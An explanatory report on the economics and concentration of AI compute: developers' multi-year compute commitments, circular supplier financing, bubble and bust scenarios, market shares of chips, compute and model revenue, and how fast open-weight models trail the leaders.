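Filings for Anthropic's stock-market listing in November disclosed $895.4 billion of purchase and lease commitments as of 30 September, nearly all for compute and infrastructure. About $447.5 billion of this falls in the period to the end of 2030, and almost all the rest between 2031 and 2045, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026). Some contracts are take-or-pay, so Anthropic pays for the capacity whether or not it uses it. But about $213.8 billion is in arrangements that carry termination rights or start only if certain conditions are met. Contracts without a fixed price could add $150–175 billion to the total.

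Anthropic's compute commitments to 2030 average about $105 billion a year, while its third-quarter revenue was running at $68 billion a year. The next twelve months' payments, at $69.8 billion, would use about all of that revenue. To pay for its compute from sales, Anthropic has to keep growing, but much more slowly than it has recently, when its revenue grew twelvefold in a year.

Most of the money will go to a few suppliers. *Anthropic’s quarterly revenue jumps to $17B, losses grow ahead of IPO* (Deutscher, 2026) reports that Google and the chip designer Broadcom account for nearly a third of the commitments, and that Amazon, Oracle and SpaceX each have deals worth more than $100 billion. Anthropic’s business with SpaceX has evidently grown well beyond the May contract.

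OpenAI expects to spend about $750 billion on compute through 2030, according to Parekh, up from a forecast of $665 billion earlier in the year. This spending forecast is not directly comparable to Anthropic's signed commitments, half of which fall after 2030. Spread evenly over 2026 to 2030, OpenAI's spending would be $150 billion a year, nearly four times its annualized third-quarter revenue.

### Borrowed and circular money

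As their spare cash shrinks, companies borrow more. Microsoft has turned to the bond market, according to 钛媒体's *谷歌暴跌、亚马逊失血、微软发债* (2026). Other borrowing is harder to see because a separate company does it. Meta owns 20 per cent of two ventures that are building data centres in Louisiana and Texas at an expected cost of $41 billion. It will rent the finished buildings, starting in 2028 and 2029. Meta does not have to borrow the roughly $33 billion that other investors put up, but it takes on years of rent.

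Augment Pulse described a similar plan for chips in June. Investors would lend about $36 billion to buy chips for Anthropic's use, and the debt would stay off Anthropic's balance sheet. Broadcom would partly protect the lenders holding the safer debt if the chips were worth less than expected at the end of the lease. At the time, nobody had publicly confirmed that the deal had closed. If it did, part of the risk that the chips age quickly has moved from Anthropic, which uses them, to Broadcom, which profits from selling them.

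In a circular deal, a supplier funds its own customer. In November 2025 Anthropic committed to rent at least $30 billion of Microsoft's cloud capacity, which runs on Nvidia chips. In the same announcement Nvidia agreed to invest up to $10 billion in Anthropic, and Microsoft up to $5 billion. Some of the investors' money could therefore come back to them as sales.

Suppose a chip maker invests $10 billion in a developer, which spends it all on the maker's chips. The chip maker has its cash back, reports $10 billion of sales and owns shares in the developer. If the developer finds enough paying customers, the shares are valuable and both companies do well. If it doesn't, the chip maker has in effect given its chips away, and its sales overstated demand. It also loses a customer at the same time as the shares lose value.

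The same applies to cloud providers. Amazon supplies Anthropic with compute and owns part of the company. In one quarter of 2026, it marked up the value of its Anthropic shares by about $50.5 billion, according to AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview*. A fall in Anthropic's value would reverse some of that gain just as Amazon began to worry about its contracts with Anthropic.

So far, Anthropic has mostly been able to pay its suppliers without needing the money they invested in it. Mowshowitz (2026) calculates in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the company had raised $141 billion and still had $131 billion. According to Sacra, its operations brought in $6.6 billion more cash than they used in the first nine months of 2026. OpenAI is a better example of a company that relies on its suppliers' money. Its costs are about double its revenue, and it depends on investors to cover the difference. Microsoft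 has been one of the largest of those investors.

### Who is making money?

| Company | Quarter in 2026 | Revenue | Profit or loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | August to October | $115.8 billion | Net profit of $65.3 billion |
| Anthropic | July to September | $17.0 billion | Operating loss of $0.6 billion |
| OpenAI | July to September | $10 billion | Adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion |

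Nvidia's profit was more than twice the two developers' combined revenue. The Nvidia figures come from a Xinhua report in November, which says data centres supplied about 93 per cent of the company's revenue. Profit was about 56 per cent of revenue, about the same share as in Nvidia's previous financial year, when it made a profit of $120.1 billion on revenue of $215.9 billion, according to Fortune (2026).

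OpenAI's $10.9 billion operating loss excludes $2.6 billion of pay in shares, according to 金融界's *OpenAI季度营收暴增近50%至百亿美元，但亏损仍在扩大* (2026), and an operating loss isn't the same as the amount of cash used. The trend is somewhat better than the total suggests, since OpenAI lost $1.09 per dollar of revenue in the third quarter, down from $1.50 in the second.

Anthropic's accounts are even easier to misread. Its net loss for the quarter was $23.3 billion, but $21.9 billion of that arose mainly because the company had become more valuable. It had issued notes that convert into shares, and accounting rules treat a rise in their value as an expense. Excluding share-based pay and charitable donations, Anthropic made an operating profit of about $2.5 billion, or 15 per cent of revenue. That margin was down from 19 per cent in the second quarter, largely because of the cost of compute on short-term contracts,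 according to *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026). Anthropic wrote in its filing that such compute "currently costs significantly more" than capacity under multi-year deals. Deutscher puts the resulting charge at $5 billion.

Anthropic had more demand than it had planned for, and that charge shows that much of the extra income went to the owners of spare chips because compute was scarce. Customers also gained from price cuts and discounts, which reduced Anthropic's revenue growth between the second and third quarters by about $600 million.

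The companies that make chips and their components are collecting most of the rent. Klein says that Nvidia, Broadcom, TSMC and the memory makers Micron, Samsung and SK Hynix capture much of the value. Some of their profit pays for past research and for the risk of building factories, so not all of it is rent. The rest looks like quasi-rent, because Google already supplies Anthropic with chips it designed and memory makers can build more factories. The hyperscalers earn large profits too, but mostly from businesses they had before the boom.

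### What a trillion dollars of equipment has to earn

Suppose that companies buy $1 trillion of AI equipment that works for six years and is then worth nothing. Simply recovering the price takes $167 billion a year. Investors also want a return on the money still tied up in the equipment. If they require 10 per cent a year, the equal yearly payment that repays them is

payment = *P* × *r* / (1 − (1 + *r*)⁻ⁿ)

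where *P* is the price, *r* the required return and *n* the life in years. For six years this comes to $230 billion.

The equipment also costs money to run. Electricity costs up to a tenth of the rent on an H100, so a fifth of revenue is a reasonable allowance for power, space and staff. Revenue would then have to be $287 billion a year to leave $230 billion after these costs.

| Working life | Recovering the price | Adding a 10% return | Adding running costs |
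|---|---|---|---|
| Six years | $167 billion | $230 billion | $287 billion a year |
| Three years | $333 billion | $402 billion | $503 billion a year |

Halving the life raises the revenue needed by 75 per cent. Raising the required return from 10 to 15 per cent matters much less, bringing the totals to about $330 billion and $547 billion. The calculation assumes the same income every year, but rents usually fall as chips age, so the first years would have to bring in more.

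Google told investors in October that about 65 per cent of its spending on technical infrastructure went on servers and networking equipment, which generally have useful lives of six years, and the rest on data centres, which last seven to 40 years. With that split, and buildings that last 20 years, earning back $1 trillion would take about $240 billion a year if the equipment lasted six years and $380 billion if it lasted three.

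The revenue needed also grows over time, because companies are spending at that rate every year. If they bought $1 trillion of equipment annually, the machines in use would eventually need to earn about $1.7 trillion a year with a six-year life, or $1.5 trillion with a three-year life. The totals are close because the longer life leaves twice as many machines in use, all of which must earn back their cost. But with a three-year life, customers would be paying nearly as much for half as many machines, and the industry would have three years instead of six to find those customers. Capex Watch's *The Trillion-Dollar Capex Bet* (2026) reaches a similar figure by a different method. It starts from $3.5–4 trillion of hyperscaler spending through 2030 and chips that last three to five years, and concludes that the sector needs $1.3–1.5 trillion of revenue a year to break even.

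OpenAI and Anthropic together earned revenue at an annual rate of about $108 billion in the third quarter. Their revenue would have to grow fourteenfold to reach $1.5 trillion, which would take nearly four years if it doubled every year and about six and a half if it grew by 50 per cent a year. The equipment has other sources of income, since Google and Meta use much of theirs for search, advertising and their own models. But the two developers can't spend all their revenue on compute, because they have staff and other bills to pay.

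### Is it a bubble?

People who see a bubble say investors are paying for revenue that may never come. The required revenue is many times today's, much of the money is starting to come from lenders, and circular deals make demand look stronger than it is. The revenue figures have also been unreliable. In October OpenAI reported annualised revenue of about $50 billion, a figure that scales up a recent period to a full year. Landymore (2026), in *OpenAI Is Sustaining Enormous Losses*, notes that this was $20 billion less than the company had told investors a month before.

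Three of the four largest spenders are now spending more cash than they bring in, which makes it much harder to argue that profits, not debt, are paying for the boom. Fortune (2026) explains that most investors took comfort from that argument until recently, because it seemed to set AI apart from the American railways of the nineteenth century.

Another reply is that the data centres already have customers. 钛媒体 reports that cloud providers' order books are full into 2028. But a good part of those orders comes from developers such as Anthropic, whose ability to pay depends on the same future revenue that the sceptics doubt. The orders show that developers are confident, but not whether demand from their own customers will follow.

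Revenue growth is better evidence of whether the spending can be earned back. Anthropic's revenue grew 47 per cent in the third quarter, down from 144 per cent in the second, but that rate would still more than quadruple revenue in a year. OpenAI's revenue also grew by nearly 50 per cent. If growth slowed to a doubling every year, the spending could plausibly pay off for equipment that lasts six years. It would be hard to justify if the equipment lasted only three years, or if growth fell much below doubling. Investors are still willing to take the risk. Anthropic raised a record $81.3 billion in its listing, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026).

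Investors can also lose their money on a technology that succeeds. In *By 1873, The Railroad Boom Had Built Some Of The Largest Fortunes*, Tiarsmith (2026) recounts how the 1873 failure of Jay Cooke's bank, which had financed railway building, ruined more than 100 American railways and started a five-year depression. Tiarsmith also cites a forecast in a Brookings paper that the AI build-out will take up a larger share of the economy than the railways did. A historian interviewed by the journalist Derek Thompson points to further crashes in the early 1880s and the 1890s. Americans kept using the tracks throughout. AI chips would be less useful after a crash than the tracks were, since they would be out of date within years, though the buildings and grid connections would last longer.

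### Who would be left after a bust?

Tom Wheeler, who chaired the US Federal Communications Commission from 2013 to 2017, warns in *How an AI bust can make Big AI bigger* (2026) that a railway-style collapse could strengthen the largest technology companies by letting them absorb their rivals, unless regulators act first. The precedent is the crash of 1893, after which J. P. Morgan and other bankers combined many bankrupt railway lines into a few large systems.

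In an AI bust, the most exposed companies would be those with heavy debts or take-or-pay contracts and little other income. They would have to sell chips, sites or themselves when few others could afford to buy. The hyperscalers could probably wait out the bust, because they would still earn money from search, advertising and software. AI Now Institute similarly argues that they have enough money to bear short-term losses and come out ahead in the long run. Princeton CITP's *Why the GenAI Infrastructure Boom May Break Historical Patterns* adds that the benefits of past building booms spread widely but that present conditions make this less likely, although open-weight models could remain useful after a bust.

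The hyperscalers would have less financial flexibility than their profits suggest. Cutting capital expenditure would normally restore their cash quickly, but at the end of September Google alone had $924 billion of future purchase commitments and another $152 billion in leases that had not started and other obligations. Amazon and Google would also lose income if Anthropic could not honour its contracts with them, which Parekh values together at more than $300 billion over about ten years. Anthropic might itself be a buyer, since even before the listing it had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit, enough to cover two years of payments at the rate due over the next twelve months.

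Wheeler's argument is therefore stronger for small clouds and start-ups than for Anthropic, and OpenAI's position would depend on whether investors were still willing to fund it. Regulators would also find it harder to object to mergers in a crisis, because American law makes an exception for a company that would otherwise fail and has no buyer that would do less harm to competition. A bust would produce plenty of companies that could claim this exception.

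## How concentrated is AI capability today?

Whether AI capability is concentrated depends on which market one measures. One company in Taiwan, TSMC, makes almost every leading AI chip. OpenAI probably used more computing power than any other developer at the end of 2025, but it had only about a tenth of the world's supply.

The usual measure of concentration is the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, the sum of the squares of all firms' percentage market shares. A monopoly scores 10,000, and a market of ten equal firms scores 1,000. The 2023 US merger guidelines call a market highly concentrated above 1,800, which is between the scores for five and six equal firms.

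AI companies publish few of the numbers needed for this calculation, so most public figures are estimates by Epoch AI. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), an annual collection of AI statistics, also takes its computing data from Epoch AI, so agreement between the two is not independent confirmation.

### One foundry

TSMC fabricates virtually every leading AI chip, according to Stanford HAI, which gives no exact share. Chip designers' shipments allow a rough estimate. Of the five largest designers, only Huawei relies mainly on factories other than TSMC's, and it supplied about 3 per cent of the computing power that the five shipped in the last quarter of 2025. That leaves TSMC with about 97 per cent, which gives an index of roughly 9,400. TSMC's true share may be a little lower, because this estimate leaves out smaller Chinese designers.

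TSMC also does the advanced packaging for high-end AI chips, according to Epoch AI's data on chip components. The memory for these chips comes mainly from SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron. A market with only three firms has a Herfindahl-Hirschman index of at least 3,333, so memory is also highly concentrated, but a buyer who loses one supplier can still try the other two.

TSMC's expansion in the United States began operating in 2025. It slightly reduces the chip supply's dependence on Taiwan, but the supply still depends just as much on TSMC.

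### Nvidia and the chips its customers design

Nvidia accounted for about two-thirds of the AI computing power shipped in the last quarter of 2025. Voronoi's *The Companies That Sell the Most AI Chips* puts Nvidia's shipments at 2.96 million H100-equivalents, against 976,000 for Google, 226,000 for AMD, 221,000 for Amazon and 132,000 for Huawei. These figures give a Herfindahl-Hirschman index of about 4,800.

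Companies that wanted to own their chips had even less choice. Google and Amazon rented out time on the chips they designed but did not sell them. Nvidia accounted for 89 per cent of the computing power in chips from the other three designers. Buyers' options have started to widen, since Broadcom, which helps produce Google's chips, planned to sell some to outside customers such as Anthropic in 2026.

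Google's chip shipments doubled from the previous quarter to 2 million H100-equivalents in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*. But the computing power sold worldwide each quarter has been growing about 2.5-fold a year. If that pace held, the worldwide total that quarter was about 9 million H100-equivalents, and Google's share was about 22 per cent, the same as in late 2025.

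Nvidia doesn't regularly publish how many of each chip it sells, so Epoch AI estimates the numbers. It divides Nvidia's reported revenue among chip types using remarks in the company's earnings reports, then uses estimated prices to convert revenue into chip counts. According to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, most of the resulting 90 per cent intervals span a factor of about two, and the figures for Amazon are the least certain. Errors of that size would not change the conclusion about chip design. If Nvidia had shipped a third less than estimated and other companies had shipped the same, the index would still be about 4,000.

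### Who owns the computers?

Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71 per cent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent in early 2024. Google alone held about 5 million H100-equivalents, or a quarter of the total, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026). Google's own chips provided almost 4 million of these, with an uncertainty interval of 3.1 to 4.5 million. Meta owned about 2.3 million H100-equivalents, and CoreWeave, the largest neocloud, owned about 850,000.

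The index for ownership is only about 1,200, even though five companies hold 71 per cent. This estimate assumes that Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle held equal shares of the part of that 71 per cent not held by Google and Meta, and that all other owners were small. A less equal split might add a hundred points. The index is well below the threshold because only Google has much more than about a tenth of the total.

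To estimate who owns Nvidia's AI chips, Epoch AI divides Nvidia's sales among its customers. Nvidia has said several times that its largest cloud customers bring in about half of its data-centre revenue. Epoch AI splits that half using analysts' estimates and checks the result against each company's capital expenditure. One Bloomberg team, for example, attributed 19 per cent of Nvidia's total revenue to Microsoft and 5.6 per cent to Google. Epoch AI then raises the hyperscalers' chip counts by 3 to 6 per cent, because they pay less for each server. It cannot attribute about a quarter of the computing power from Nvidia chips to specific owners, many of which are probably neoclouds.

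The 71 per cent figure may be slightly too low. In April 2026, a day after publishing it, Epoch AI announced a correction: it had counted some of Oracle's chips twice, which inflated the world total by about 5 per cent. If Epoch AI calculated the 71 per cent from the inflated total, the five companies' share was nearer 75 per cent.

"Owner" is also a loose term here. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* credits a data centre to the company that runs it, even when outside investors own part of it, as they do with SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. It also credits rented chips to the cloud company rather than the customer, so Anthropic and OpenAI hardly appear in the ownership data, although they are among the largest users.

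### Who uses them?

Epoch AI estimates how much compute five leading developers had for research, training and inference in December 2025. Meta Superintelligence Labs is Meta's division for frontier models, and SpaceXAI is the former xAI, now part of SpaceX.

| Developer | Median, millions of H100-equivalents | 90% interval | Share of the five | Share of 16 million worldwide |
|---|---|---|---|---|
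| OpenAI | 1.74 | 1.25–2.19 | 28% | 10.9% |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 | 1.01–2.55 | 26% | 9.9% |
| Anthropic | 1.19 | 0.84–1.72 | 19% | 7.4% |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 | 0.61–1.64 | 16% | 6.2% |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 | 0.55–0.70 | 10% | 3.8% |

If these five developers are the whole market, the index is about 2,200, and the market is highly concentrated by the US standard. If the market is instead all AI compute in operation, about 16 million H100-equivalents, they contribute only about 325 points to the index.

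Five firms score at least 2,000 even if they are exactly equal, so defining the market as five firms guarantees that it will count as highly concentrated. The score of 2,200 shows only that the five are fairly evenly matched, since about four and a half equal firms would have the same score. The 325 points are not a complete index, because they leave out every other user. If none of the others used more than SpaceXAI, they could add at most about 240 points, for a total of about 560.

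The right market for measuring concentration depends on the question. Meta uses many of its chips to choose posts and advertisements for Instagram. A company that needs a leading model to write software cannot use those chips in place of OpenAI's, so the relevant market for it is the small one, which excludes them. The larger market, which includes them, matters for estimating how much more compute the leading developers could get by outbidding other users.

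The figure of 16 million comes from Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). Chip makers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, and the estimate assumes that chips start running one quarter after they are sold. The five developers would then have used 38 per cent of the running chips. If the delay was two quarters, only about 12 million were running and the five used 51 per cent. Epoch AI's conclusion that they used less than half is therefore probably right, but not certain.

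The estimates for individual developers vary a good deal in quality. SpaceXAI's range is narrow because most of its chips were in two large data centres whose capacity outsiders can estimate. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI had 1.74 million chips, based on the electrical capacity the company had disclosed. A second estimate, based on OpenAI's cloud spending, was close, at 1.64 million.

The estimate for Anthropic starts from an OpenAI memo telling investors that Anthropic had 1.4 gigawatts. OpenAI is a competitor and so not an ideal source, and Anthropic's reported cloud bill for 2025 was only 42 per cent of OpenAI's, which suggests a lower number. But an Amazon campus in Indiana held about 470,000 H100-equivalents, apparently all for Anthropic, and Anthropic rented many more chips elsewhere. An estimate of around a million H100-equivalents or more seems reasonable.

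The figures for Google DeepMind and Meta are the least reliable because they depend on how each parent company divides its chips between its AI lab and everything else, which neither publishes. Google says about half of its machine-learning compute goes to its cloud division, but that division rents chips to outsiders and also runs Google's Gemini models for business customers. The interval for DeepMind is wide enough that the lab may well have had more compute than OpenAI.

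### Two developers pull ahead

Spending figures suggest that OpenAI and Anthropic have gained share since then. Josh You's *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* puts Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure at just under $10 billion for the third quarter of 2026. Its spending has been growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold, while the computing power sold worldwide has grown about 2.5-fold. Some of the extra spending went on higher rents, so the two companies' compute has grown less than their spending.

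Small differences in growth rates compound quickly. In an illustration from Epoch AI, two developers together start with a fifth of the world's compute and quadruple it every year while the world total triples. Their combined share doubles in two and a half years and reaches about 80 per cent within five. At that point their compute could grow only as fast as chip production.

Dylan Patel, the founder of SemiAnalysis, expects this sooner. He forecasts that OpenAI and Anthropic will control most of the world's usable AI compute by 2028, according to Wallstreetcn's *到2028年，全球大部分AI算力只属于两家公司*. He expects them to take half of all new capacity by the end of 2027. Since each new generation of chips does three to five times as much work per watt, that half would soon provide more compute than all older capacity. The most doubtful assumption in both projections is that the two companies can keep raising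 or earning the money they need.

Use of AI chips can also become more concentrated without a merger. In May, Anthropic agreed to rent SpaceX's Colossus 1 data centre, which has about 300,000 H100-equivalents. Counting that capacity as Anthropic's instead of SpaceXAI's in the December figures raises the five-firm index by about 140 points. Under the merger guidelines, a merger that adds more than 100 points in a highly concentrated market is presumed to harm competition. Either side can end the lease with 90 days' notice, so it is much less permanent than a merger, but while it lasts it has a similar effect on who can use the chips.

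### Who sells access to models?

Model sales are more concentrated than compute. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, China's six leading AI firms together have about a tenth of the combined revenue of Anthropic and OpenAI. In the third quarter, Anthropic had revenue of $17.0 billion and OpenAI $10 billion, so the six Chinese firms would have had about $2.7 billion. That would give Anthropic 57 per cent of the eight companies' revenue and OpenAI 34 per cent, for a Herfindahl-Hirschman index of about 4,400.

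The big omission is Google, which counts its sales of Gemini to businesses as part of its cloud revenue. If Google sold as much model access as OpenAI, the index would fall to about 3,100. It would take many more sellers of that size to bring it under 1,800.

Anthropic's revenue lead over OpenAI is partly due to accounting, since only Anthropic counts all sales of its models through cloud companies as its own revenue. Under a new agreement with Microsoft in April 2026, OpenAI no longer receives even a share of such sales. Epoch AI estimates that cloud sales made up 20 to 25 per cent of Anthropic's model revenue in 2025. If they made up a similar part of its revenue in the third quarter, they came to about $4 billion. Without them, Anthropic would still be ahead, with $13 billion to OpenAI's $10 billion.

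Revenue is also only one measure of the market. OpenAI serves around a billion people, many of whom pay nothing, so it would look much larger in a count of users. And a company that downloads an open-weight model and runs it on its own chips adds nothing to any developer's sales. Of the 95 notable models that Stanford HAI counted for 2025, developers released 45 through paid or free online access, and the next most common form of release was open weights without restrictions. Model use is therefore probably less concentrated than revenue.

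### Why China has 5 per cent, or 15

The United States has about 72 per cent of the AI compute installed since 2022 and China about 10 per cent, according to Epoch AI's October 2026 analysis of customs and production records. If countries are treated as firms, these shares give a Herfindahl-Hirschman index of at least 5,300. American companies own an even larger share because they also have data centres abroad. The five hyperscalers, CoreWeave and SpaceX alone owned about 78 per cent of the world total at the end of 2025.

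The American share is similar in every count, but the Chinese share varies by a factor of three.

| What the count covers | Date | China's share |
|---|---|---|
| Chips that Chinese companies bought legally or that Huawei made | End of 2025 | Just over 5% |
| The same, plus an estimate of smuggled chips | End of 2025 | About 9% |
| Chips that reached or stayed in China, from trade and production records | 2022 to 2026 | About 10% |
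| Known computing clusters in China | May 2025 | 15% |

The 15 per cent represents far fewer chips than the 5 per cent because it is a share of a much smaller total. The 5 per cent is a share of all the leading AI chips sold in the world. The 15 per cent, from an older count by Epoch AI, is a share of only the computing clusters that researchers had identified, which held 10 to 20 per cent of world capacity, according to Tech Jack Solutions' *Epoch AI*. The world had about 10 to 12 million H100-equivalents in the spring of 2025, so the identified clusters held between 1 and 2.5 million, and 15 per cent of that is 150,000 to 380,000. Chip Briefing's *Weekly* quotes a New York Times figure of about 1.16 million for Chinese companies at the end of 2025.

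China's share of the clusters was probably overstated because researchers had missed even more of the American total. A hyperscaler's chips are spread over many sites, and the company has little reason to describe each site. According to a Federal Reserve staff note (2026), the Chinese cluster data are lower bounds because China's computing infrastructure is opaque. That is true of the number of chips, but China's share can still be too high if the count for other countries is even less complete.

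The cluster count is also older, and China's share has fallen as American companies have bought more. It classifies machines by location, whereas the ownership data classify them by the owner's nationality. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), the paper behind the cluster count, notes that location doesn't determine who uses a machine, because many systems are available remotely. For example, ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, is a customer of Oracle's AI cloud, and neither measure counts such rentals abroad as Chinese.

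Smuggling accounts for much of the remaining difference. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought about 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, in breach of American export controls. It combines two methods. One counts chips reported in indictments and the news as missing on the way to legitimate buyers, and adjusts for undetected cases. The other multiplies the number of sellers on China's grey market by their likely sales. The 90 per cent interval runs from 290,000 to 1.6 million, mainly because nobody knows what fraction of smuggling is detected. Including smuggled chips, China's share at the end of 2025 was between about 7 and 14 per cent, with a middle estimate of 9 per cent, close to the figure from trade records.

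Measuring compute in H100-equivalents understates China's capability for some purposes. Nvidia designed its H20 chip for the Chinese market with little processing power but fast memory. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates that China bought about 1.5 million H20s, which count as only 224,000 H100-equivalents, although an H20 is arguably better than an H100 at inference. If each H20 counted as one H100, China's legal stock would roughly double. That adjustment would make sense when comparing how many customers each country can serve, but not when comparing how large a model each can train.

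Chinese factories are unlikely to close the gap soon. Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce less than 4 per cent as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026. Huawei's data centre in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, has about 7 per cent of the capacity of Colossus 2, the largest in the world.

Data centre counts are much less useful than any of these measures, because a small server hall in Frankfurt and a gigawatt campus in Texas each count as one. According to Stanford HAI, the United States has 5,427 data centres, Germany 529 and China 449, but Germany does not have more AI capability than China.

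### Unequal inputs, similar test scores

Models are much closer in performance than their developers are in compute. On the 2025 American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a competition for high-school students, leading models from Google, OpenAI, xAI and Anthropic scored 95.7, 94.3, 92.7 and 91.3 per cent respectively, according to Stanford HAI. By the end of 2025 OpenAI had nearly three times as much compute as xAI, yet its model scored less than two points higher.

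Countries show the same pattern. China produced 30 of the 95 notable models of 2025, nearly a third, with about a tenth of the world's compute. The United States produced 50. Epoch AI's staff choose the notable models by hand, for reasons including historical interest and citations as well as performance, so the count is weak evidence of which country has the best model.

A developer can achieve a lot with a small budget by spending it well. Olmo 3.1 Think 32B, an open model from the non-profit Allen Institute for AI, has about 32 billion parameters. xAI's Grok 4 has nearly 90 times as many, but Stanford HAI calls their results comparable on several tests and credits Olmo's performance to careful selection of training data.

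"Comparable" is generous for the mathematics exam, on which Olmo 3 scored 78.1 per cent, according to the report's chart. It got about 22 per cent of the questions wrong, while Google's model got about 4 per cent wrong. On a long task, where one mistake can spoil the result, that fivefold difference in errors matters more than the 18-point difference in scores. The leading models scored so close to the maximum that the exam barely separated them, and a harder one might well have shown wider gaps among them too.

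Test scores also don't measure how many questions a model's owner has the computing power to answer. If OpenAI and SpaceXAI had equally good models that needed the same computing power per answer, and both devoted the same share of their chips to customers, OpenAI could still have answered nearly three times as many questions at the end of 2025.

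## How fast can others catch up with the leaders?

The best open-weight models are about half a year behind the best closed models on the market. Many open-weight developers have stayed that close with roughly a tenth of the leaders' compute, largely by copying what works. Whether they can continue to do so depends on how much the leaders gain from higher revenue and from using their own AI in research.

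### How many months behind?

From January to late May 2026, the best open-weight models were on average four months behind the best closed models, according to Epoch AI. It compared them on its Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks, or standard tests, into one number. For each day in that period, Epoch AI took the best open-weight model and found the last date on which the best closed model was not clearly better. This method favors the open models because it counts a statistical tie as catching up. If the open model has to score higher outright, the lag is six months.

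The Chinese developer Moonshot released Kimi K2.6 in April 2026. It scored 151.6, just above OpenAI's GPT-5 from the previous August (150.0) and below Google's Gemini 3 Pro from November (153.5). OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro came out three days after Kimi K2.6 and scored 159.4. A difference of about 8 points was typical of the period, with a 90 per cent interval from 7 to 11.

Later estimates cover narrower skills. The UK's AI Security Institute put the best open models four to seven months behind in cyber capabilities, according to Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026). Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists two estimates from the autumn, one for cyber capabilities and one for working out furniture assembly from photographs.

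| Skill | Date | Lag | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| General, counting ties | January to May 2026 | 4 months | Epoch AI |
| General, higher score required | January to May 2026 | 6 months | Epoch AI |
| Cyber | August 2026 | 4–7 months | Semafor |
| Furniture assembly | September 2026 | About 7 months | Epoch AI |
| Cyber | October 2026 | 6–7 months | Epoch AI |

The autumn figures are longer, but they measure different things, so they don't show that the lag is growing. All the figures may understate the lag. Open models tend to do worse on private tests, probably because their developers train harder for the public ones, and the leading companies don't release everything they have.

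*Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, SemiAnalysis, 2026) measures how long open models took to match the first closed model of each new kind. OpenAI's o1-preview, the first "reasoning" model, kept its lead for 8.5 months. Among models that work as agents, Claude Opus 4.5 kept its lead for 4.8 months and GPT-5.2 for six. The analysis concludes that the catch-up time halves with each generation. Three generations are limited evidence for that trend, and a drop from 8.5 months to six is less than a third. By the time the open models had caught up, the leaders were selling something better.

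### How capability spreads

Some of the leaders' knowledge spreads through published research, and some spreads because a new product shows competitors what is possible. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's model for predicting protein structures, within seven months of its release, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026). Several developers also built reasoning models within months of OpenAI's o1, some with several times less training compute.

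Staff who change employers take unpublished knowledge with them, including which experiments failed. This can help other developers catch up, but staff also move to the leaders, which pay more. A junior researcher earns about $350,000 a year at OpenAI or Anthropic and $100,000–200,000 at DeepSeek, a Chinese developer. Staff moves may therefore help the leaders as much as their rivals.

Followers also save money by waiting. By Epoch AI's estimates, training DeepSeek-V3 in late 2024 took less than a sixth as many calculations as training GPT-4, which came out 21 months earlier. DeepSeek-V3 still scored higher on the capabilities index, with 133 against 126 for the original GPT-4. The comparison leaves out the cost of experiments, which usually exceeds that of the final training run. Leaders also benefit from more efficient training and can use the savings to build a better model.

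Open-weight releases let a developer start from someone else's finished model. *Two Loops*, a paper for a US congressional commission, reports that most Chinese developers publish their weights (Luong, 2026). By March 2026, Hugging Face, a website for sharing models, listed more than 100,000 models derived from Alibaba's Qwen family. A company can't recall weights once they are public, but it can keep its next model closed. Alibaba has shown signs of doing so, and Meta, once a prominent advocate of open models, has wavered.

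### Learning from a stronger model's answers

In distillation, a developer sends many questions to a stronger model (the teacher), keeps the good answers and trains its own model (the student) to produce similar ones. In the strict sense of the term, the student also learns the probability that the teacher assigns to each possible next token, but outsiders usually see only the text. Even with only the text, the student can skip much of the trial and error that produced those answers.

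DeepSeek tested this by training smaller Qwen models on the output of its own reasoning model, R1. The results depended on the skill tested and the size of the smaller model.

| Model | Active parameters | Mathematics test (MATH) | Graduate science test (GPQA) |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1, the teacher | 37 billion | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Large student | 32 billion | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Medium student | 7 billion | 92.8% | 49.1% |
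| Small student | 1.5 billion | 83.9% | 33.8% |

The smallest student model kept most of R1's ability in mathematics but little of its ability in science. Each question on GPQA, the science test, has four possible answers, so guessing would score 25 per cent. Distillation seems to transfer a narrow skill much better than broad knowledge.

Distillation doesn't take much data. About 4 billion tokens are enough to distil R1, while MiniMax's 13 million exchanges with Claude may have yielded 100 billion tokens. Epoch AI guesses that distillation lets a developer reach broadly similar capability with several times less compute, though probably not ten times less. The evidence is thin, since it mixes savings in data with savings in model size. A follower would still need reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by attempting tasks and receiving rewards for success.

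### The open models of late 2026

Moonshot's Kimi K3 came closer to the leaders than earlier open models had. It scored higher than Claude Fable 5, one of the two best closed models at the time, on a set of agent tests that Cloutier and colleagues chose. They still preferred Fable for their own work, partly because Anthropic had built better software around it and because developers can train for public tests. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, scaling01 wrote that Kimi K3 made the American lead less clear, but warned that a model can catch up in coding and still be worse at other things.

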